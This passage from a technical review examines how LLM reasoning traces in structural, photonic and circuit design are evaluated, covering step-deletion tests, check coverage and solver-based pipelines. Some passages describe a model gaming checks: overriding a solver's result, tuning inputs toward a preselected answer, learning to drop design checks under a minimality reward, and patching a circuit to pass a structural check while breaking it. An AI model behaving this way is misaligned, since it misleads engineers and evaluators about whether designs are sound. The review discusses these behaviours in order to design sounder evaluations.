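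Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, took more care to avoid such cases. They used five open models and two sets of mathematics problems, and kept only problems that a model usually got wrong without reasoning. Before the deletion test, they removed any step that gave away the answer by itself. They also cut each trace off at the earliest point from which the model could reach the correct answer, which removed any later checking. A set of steps counted as sufficient if the model answered correctly from it in at least four of five attempts and might plausibly have written it.

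The best method ranked steps by how strongly each one influenced later steps inside the network, and it left 18–31% of the shortened trace. Deleting steps in random order left 22–33%, so the ranking helped only a little. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the steps by reading them, 31–43% survived. This was worse than random order, but the random version had the advantage of trying every step.

Gemini also did poorly when the researchers asked it to identify removable steps. It was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small classifier trained on the model's activations was right about 80% of the time or more. An LLM judge that reads an engineering trace is therefore unlikely to identify which steps the model could do without, even if it is good at spotting wrong ones.

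Other researchers use deletion to make models write less. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes how to rebuild training examples so that they contain only steps that are both necessary and sufficient, and reports that accuracy stays the same or improves. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) scores each step by making targeted changes to the model's parameters. Deleting the low-scoring steps generally preserved accuracy better than deletion based on attention or on the model's uncertainty, especially when many steps were deleted. These scores can also guide training so that the model learns to leave out redundant steps.

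### Deleting lines from a beam calculation

The following trace for the 6 m beam has 11 lines, all of them correct.

| Line | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each support carries 30 kN | Derivation, but unused |
| 2 | M = wL²/8 = 45 kN·m | Derivation |
| 3 | Required modulus = 300 cm³ | Derivation |
| 4 | The IPE 240 has 324.3 cm³, so choose it | Derivation |
| 5 | The IPE 220 has only 251.9 cm³ | Check that no lighter size works |
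| 6 | Stress in the IPE 240 = 139 MPa, below 150 | Strength check |
| 7 | Second moment of area of the IPE 240 = 3,892 cm⁴ | Deflection check |
| 8 | Deflection of the IPE 240 = 20.6 mm | Deflection check |
| 9 | The limit is 30 mm, so the IPE 240 passes | Deflection check |
| 10 | The floor slab restrains the top flange | Assumption |
| 11 | Use the IPE 240 | Answer |

The deletion algorithm could easily reduce this to line 11, because a model can copy the answer from it. Removing every line that gives the answer away, as Nikankin and colleagues do, would probably remove lines 6 to 9 before anyone had tested whether they were needed, because a check has to say which beam it is checking. It might also remove line 3, since a model that can look up section sizes needs only the 300 cm³ to find the answer.

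A better approach for a calculation like this is to start from the answer and trace back through every line it depends on. Line 11 uses line 4, line 4 uses line 3, and line 3 uses line 2, which needs only the load and span from the brief. This requires no model runs and leaves the derivation intact. It shows which lines the calculation needs, but not which ones the model used.

The support reaction in line 1 isn't needed with this method because wL²/8 uses the load and span directly. Whoever designs the supports will want the 30 kN figure, but it isn't part of the brief.

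The deflection check is also surplus, though a reviewer would insist on it. If the limit were 1/360 of the span, or 16.7 mm, the same three lines would show that the IPE 240 fails. A check that passes never changes the design, but nobody can be sure it will pass until someone has done it. A minimality test therefore classes every successful check as surplus.

The assumption about the floor slab is perhaps the worst line to delete. The calculation would stay the same, but a reader would have no other warning about sideways buckling.

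### Scoring derivations and checks separately

If an evaluator gave this trace a single score for minimality, it would score 36%, because only 4 of its 11 lines would count as needed. A model that left out all the checks and the assumption would write five lines and score 80%. Training a model to raise this score would probably teach it to stop checking its designs, even if the same training worked well on mathematics problems.

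The evaluator can avoid this by scoring the lines that derive the result separately from those that verify it. In the derivation, one line of four is unused. For the checks, a better measure is

coverage = requirements that the trace checks / requirements in the brief.

The brief sets a stress limit and a deflection limit and asks for the lightest section. The full trace covers all three requirements, so it scores 3/3. Without lines 7 to 9, it would score 2/3. Assumptions need their own list because a brief may not mention them.

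Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, recommend something similar for medicine. They would score completeness separately from correctness, and cap the total when a response leaves out something essential for safety, so that good marks elsewhere can't make up for it. In a study they cite, models satisfied 80–90% of the low-stakes checklist items but only 32–42% of the safety-critical ones. A cap would suit the deflection check and the floor-slab assumption for the same reason.

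An evaluator can also test whether a check influences the answer by editing the check so that it fails. If line 8 were edited to give a deflection of 36 mm, a model that uses the check would choose a stiffer beam. This test is close to the circuit definition of minimality, under which a part belongs if it matters in some conditions. It suits engineering records better than the deletion algorithm does.

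None of this justifies padding, which takes time to review. At 30 seconds a line, an engineer needs about five and a half minutes for 11 lines and 20 minutes for 40. More lines also mean more chances for an error, including errors in lines that nobody needed. If each line independently had a 1% chance of containing a slip, an 11-line trace would contain at least one about 10% of the time, and a 40-line trace about 33% of the time.

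Padding can also hide an error by making it look confirmed. Suppose the model uses wL²/9 and gets a moment of 40 kN·m. A strength check based on that moment gives 123 MPa and passes, because it repeats the mistake. The deflection check also passes, because it never uses the moment. The reader sees two successful checks below a wrong formula. Calculating the moment from the support reaction would have exposed the error, because 3 × 30 − 45 gives 45 kN·m, not 40. But in a correct trace, the deletion algorithm might discard that second calculation as redundant.

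A reasonable rule is to give credit for a checking line only if it tests a requirement in the brief or recalculates an earlier value without using it. A strength check that uses the calculated moment earns credit for testing the stress limit, but not for confirming the moment. A line that repeats "M = 45 kN·m" earns no credit and can be left out.

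## Building systems in which the checked step decides the result

A model's answer may not depend on the steps it wrote, and testing this by editing and deleting steps takes many runs. For part of a calculation, developers can instead build the dependence into the system. The model writes a formal object, such as a set of equations, a netlist or a design file, and a solver (ordinary software that does the calculation) computes the result from that object alone. This guarantees that the result depends on the object, as long as the model can't override the solver's output.

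In *Opportunities for Large Language Models and Discourse in Engineering Design*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2023) suggested placing model calls inside a framework with a predefined causal structure, partly so that people could check the reasoning in more detail and step in at more points. Somov and colleagues' experiment was a very simple version of this, in which an external tool applied the decision rule.

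### The beam as code

In the beam example, the model could supply the load, the span and the formula for the bending moment, and a fixed program could do the rest:

```
# The model writes:
load, span = 10, 6                    # kN/m, m
def moment(w, L): return w * L**2 / 8

# The fixed program runs:
M = moment(load, span)                # 45 kN·m
W = 1000 * M / 150                    # 300 cm³
for beam in basic_IPE:                # lightest first
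    if beam.W >= W and deflection(beam, load, span) <= 30:
        print(beam.name)              # IPE 240
        break
```

If an evaluator changes the 8 to a 6, the moment becomes 60 kN·m and the program always prints IPE 270, so there is no noise to subtract. The model can't silently repair the edit because it takes no further part.

A wrong coefficient is also easier to find. If the model writes wL²/9, the error is in one short line and is sure to affect the calculation. But the program won't reject it, because dividing by 9 is a valid instruction. For a 6.5 m span, it would still print IPE 240, which is too weak.

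The developer could also take the formula away from the model. The model would state only the load, the span and how the ends are supported, and a structural analysis program would calculate the moment. That would prevent an error like wL²/9, but the model could still wrongly describe the ends as clamped. The program would then correctly size a clamped beam and choose an IPE 220, which is too weak for the real beam.

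The model can override the solver in several ways. If it writes the final message, it can name a different section from the one the solver returned, so the software should print the solver's result directly. If it can write arbitrary code, it can include a line that prints "IPE 240" whatever the load, so a form with fixed fields is safer. If it sees the result and can try again, it can adjust the inputs until the solver returns a particular section chosen in advance, though a log of every run would expose this.

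DeepForm, PhIDO and CircuitLM all have the model write a formal object, but they differ a good deal in what happens to it afterwards.

### DeepForm: formulas for communication systems

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepForm*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to turn a description of a communication system into a formula. A simple case would be the highest data rate of a radio link,

R = B log₂(1 + S/N),

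where B is the bandwidth, S the received signal power and N the noise power. With a bandwidth of 1 MHz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, R is 4 Mbit/s. Suppose the description also mentions a second transmitter, whose interference is twice as strong as the noise. Treated as extra noise, it reduces the ratio from 15 to 15/3 = 5 and the rate to about 2.6 Mbit/s. A solver would evaluate either formula, so it would not reveal that the model had left out the interference.

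DeepForm has no solver, so the formula itself is the answer. It counts as correct if it is equivalent to the formula in the published paper that the description came from. This is still outcome-based validation, but it is stricter than comparing numbers, because formulas as different as wL²/8 and wL²/9 can lead to the same beam. Wu and colleagues don't say how they decide whether two formulas are equivalent, which matters because engineers can write the same formula in many ways.

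In the first stage of training, the model learned from 5,000 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, a much larger model. R1 attempted each problem until it judged that its answer matched the published formula. If every attempt failed but one came close, R1 received the correct formula and completed the reasoning to fit it. The paper doesn't say how many examples contain this post-hoc reasoning. In the second stage, the model practised on 1,200 problems and earned a reward of 1 for a formula equivalent to the published one and 0 for any other, minus a penalty for repetition.

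Accuracy was 65.1% after the first stage and 71.4% after the second, higher than for any of the five general models in the comparison, including R1. Training on descriptions and formulas alone, without the reasoning, made the base model slightly worse. Giving −1 instead of 0 for a wrong formula lowered accuracy by 7.7%.

The experiment without reasoning is good evidence that training on written reasoning helps a model produce correct formulas, but it doesn't show that the reasoning DeepForm writes for a particular problem produced the formula below it.

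### PhIDO: design files for photonic chips

PhIDO comes closer to the beam program, because software computes the final layout from what the model wrote. Sharma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation*, describe a system that works in four stages:

1. A language model reads the request and lists the components and how they connect.
2. The model matches each component to one of 34 building blocks in a library, sets its dimensions and assigns every connection to specific ports. The result is a structured design file.
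3. Layout software places the components, routes the light channels between them and writes the mask file, which defines the pattern on the chip.
4. SAX simulates the circuit.

Software tests whether the component lists follow the required format, and a second LLM call checks the schematic's syntax. An algorithm looks for crossing connections and sends the schematic back to the model if it finds any. A design-rule check then tests the finished layout.

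In the benchmark, people reviewed each output by hand and counted it as a success if the schematic and layout were valid. The user can look at the SAX simulation, but it wasn't part of that judgment, so a circuit could pass with a poor simulated response.

One of the errors they found is similar to the wL²/9 error. The request was for interferometers whose arms differ in length by 100 micrometres, but the design file kept the library's default of 20. The layout software would draw the 20-micrometre difference without reporting an error, but anyone who compared the file with the request could see the mistake.

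Sharma and colleagues tested seven models on 102 requests, five times each. On a single attempt, OpenAI's o1 succeeded on 82% of the single-device requests and 30% of those with 3 to 15 components. It never succeeded on the largest circuits, which had 16 to 112 components. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 61%, 34% and 9% of the same three groups.

The study also reports where each attempt first failed. The error rate at a stage is

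trials that fail at the stage / trials that reach it.

On the circuits with 3 to 15 components, o1 failed in 21.3% of trials when listing the components and in another 17.7% when choosing them from the library. Only 78.7% of trials got as far as choosing components, so the error rate for that stage is 17.7/78.7, or 22.5%. The hardest requests tend to fail early, which makes the later stages look easier than they are.

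Sharma and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning on and off. Turning it on reduced the error rate for setting dimensions from 21% to 13% on single devices. On circuits with 3 to 15 components, it reduced that rate from 21% to 9% and the error rate for connections from 20% to 9%. They had to leave the equivalent option off for Nvidia's Nemotron because, with it on, the model inserted comments into its structured output, which crashed the next program. Extended reasoning seems to have helped Claude write better design files, but as with DeepForm, nobody edited individual steps.

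### CircuitLM: two layers of checks and no simulation

*CircuitLM* (Hasan, Raiyan and colleagues, 2026) designs circuits around small computers such as the Arduino, for requests like driving a solenoid. It splits the work between several agents. One lists the parts, and another retrieves their exact pin names from a library of just over 70 components. If the library lacks a part, the system stops for human review. A third agent writes a reasoning document covering power, safety and wiring. A fourth turns that document into CircuitJSON, a structured file that lists every part and pin-to-pin connection, and software then draws the schematic.

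The drawing depends on the CircuitJSON by construction, but nothing forces the CircuitJSON to follow the reasoning document. The fourth agent could correct a wrong pin in the document or introduce one of its own.

No simulator runs the circuit. Hasan and colleagues consider SPICE, the standard type of circuit simulator, unsuitable for boards dominated by digital signals and firmware. *SchGen* (2026), a study of circuit-board schematics, also rejects SPICE because most boards contain components that have no available SPICE model.

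Two layers of checks replace the simulator. A rule checker treats the circuit as a network and looks for faults such as short circuits, mismatched voltages and missing protective resistors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether the circuit would work. It can notice that two devices have their transmitting pins wired together, or that a 3.3 V output is supposed to drive a 5 V relay. In both layers, a circuit passes if it has no fatal or major faults. These checks score the circuits but don't send them back for correction.

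Hasan and colleagues ran 100 requests three times with each of five models. They also repeated the LLM judging after removing the agent that writes the reasoning document.

| Model | Passes rule checker | Passes LLM judge | Passes LLM judge, no reasoning document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 53% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86% | 40% | 39% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87% | 38% | 37% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83% | 23% | 26% |
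| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 21% | 21% |

The two checks disagree widely. Three electrical engineers, reviewing blind, agreed fairly well with both (a kappa of 0.82 for the rule checker and 0.78 for the judge), so the rule checker seems to be accurate on the faults it covers but to miss many others. Its results alone would make Llama 3.3 look nearly as good as Gemini.

Removing the reasoning document changed the judge's pass rates by at most 3 points, which could easily be chance, so the paper's results don't support its claim that the document is a crucial safety layer. The document may still prevent faults that the rule checker would catch, but the paper gives no rule-checker results with only the document removed.

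### What the solver leaves unchecked

A solver calculates whatever the object describes, even if the user wanted something else. Hedayati Pirouzan (2026), in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, measured how often this goes unnoticed. In the paper's system, the model lists a circuit's components and the point each terminal connects to. A program converts the list into a netlist, which the simulator ngspice runs. A separate structural check looks for loose terminals, missing ground connections and shorted sources.

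With GPT-4o mini, 16 of 150 circuits failed the structural check but ran in ngspice without an error or warning. Twelve of those contained exactly the requested components but had one terminal connected to nothing. Another 7 circuits passed the structural check but would not run.

For example, two equal resistors in series across a 5 V supply divide the voltage in half, so the point between them is at 2.50 V. If the far terminal of the second resistor is loose, no current flows, the first resistor drops no voltage, and the simulator reports 5.00 V at that point, which is correct for the circuit in the file.

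The rate of such errors depends on the model. Muse Spark 1.2, a stronger model, produced no structurally faulty circuits in the same 150 tasks. But a structurally sound circuit can still differ from what the user asked for, and the benchmark does not test whether a circuit works as intended.

Someone also has to decide what an incomplete request means. Sharma and colleagues found 22 requests that kept failing in an early trial. They had o1 rewrite them, and people then reviewed the new wording. One request asked for interferometers arranged as a tree with 16 outputs. The rewrite added that this takes 15 interferometers, each with one input and two outputs. In ordinary use the model makes such decisions itself, and the solver has no information about what the user intended.

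Software can at least report an unsupported request instead of approximating it. One of Hedayati Pirouzan's requests needed a relay, which was not among the system's 38 component types, and the system reported the missing type. Substituting a switch would have discarded the relay's coil and probably produced a circuit that ran without errors.

The calculation also leaves out the model's reasons for its assumptions. A form can require the model to state whether the ends of the beam are clamped and whether a floor slab restrains the top flange, which makes these assumptions easy to review. But the model may have entered free ends because the brief implied them, because most textbook beams have them, or because it had already chosen the IPE 240. The solver's result would be the same in each case. To find out which reason applied, an evaluator still has to edit the brief or the free text and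 see whether the entry in the form changes.

A passing simulation also doesn't mean that the design can be built, as *Reasoning4Sciences* notes for both circuits and photonics. PhIDO's component library is not tied to any manufacturer, so a chip factory would have to recheck the layout under its own rules. *Autonomous agentic design for photonics* (2026), which presents a later system, calls PhIDO useful progress but says that it and similar work do not yet achieve true end-to-end design across several classes of device. The system in *pcbGPT* (2026) runs the circuit code it generates and then applies electrical rules and an LLM check, but the paper says that this does not replace expert review or physical testing.

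### Separating the model from the rest of the system

The objection that a benchmark score measures the whole pipeline rather than the model clearly applies to PhIDO. For o1 on circuits with 3 to 15 components, 30.0% of trials succeeded and another 20.7% failed only in the layout software. So o1 wrote an acceptable design file in about 51% of trials, but the layout software failed on about two in five of those files.

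The software that enforces the required format worked directly only with OpenAI's models, so GPT-4o handled that step for the other models. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro pipeline, 46% of the failures in listing components came from GPT-4o's output.

Developers can answer the objection by testing or replacing one component at a time. Sharma and colleagues gave the layout software 118 prepared circuits, with no language model involved, and it routed only 74. That 37% failure rate is close to the two in five for o1's files, so the layout software probably caused most of the failures with o1's files. A newer version that could also rotate components routed 109.

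*SPARC* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about circuit diagrams by writing a SPICE program. When it used automatically extracted netlists instead of correct ones, accuracy fell by 17.8 points on one benchmark and 30.7 on another. Many of its wrong answers therefore came from misreading the diagram. Conversely, *AMSchem* (2026) draws schematics from netlists and checks the geometry with software after every revision. It reports that these checks raised the share of valid drawings across three models from 32.5% to 85.0%, though the models themselves had not improved.

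Hedayati Pirouzan ran the cleanest of these ablations, saving 45 circuits at successive stages of the same run and testing each version. Rerunning a model without one component would have mixed the component's effect with random variation.

| Version of the circuit | Structurally valid | Runs in ngspice | Has the requested components |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model first wrote it | 17 of 45 | 35 of 45 | 30 of 45 |
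| After software names the ground point | 18 of 45 | 35 of 45 | 30 of 45 |
| After the model repairs reported faults | 38 of 45 | 41 of 45 | 32 of 45 |

The repair step greatly improved the property that the structural check measures, but improved the others much less. In one circuit, the language model added a resistor to connect a loose point, which satisfied the structural check but short-circuited part of the temperature sensor's model. The circuit had run before the repair but no longer ran after it.

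Component tests have limits because the parts of a system affect one another. Sharma and colleagues tried using whichever model had scored best at each stage of PhIDO. Overall success did not improve, and component selection was worse than with any single model, probably because each model had trouble interpreting the previous one's output. A component's value also depends on the model it works with. Hedayati Pirouzan's repair step ran on 67 of the 150 circuits with GPT-4o mini but on only 3 with Muse Spark 1.2, so a team that switches models would have to repeat its ablations.
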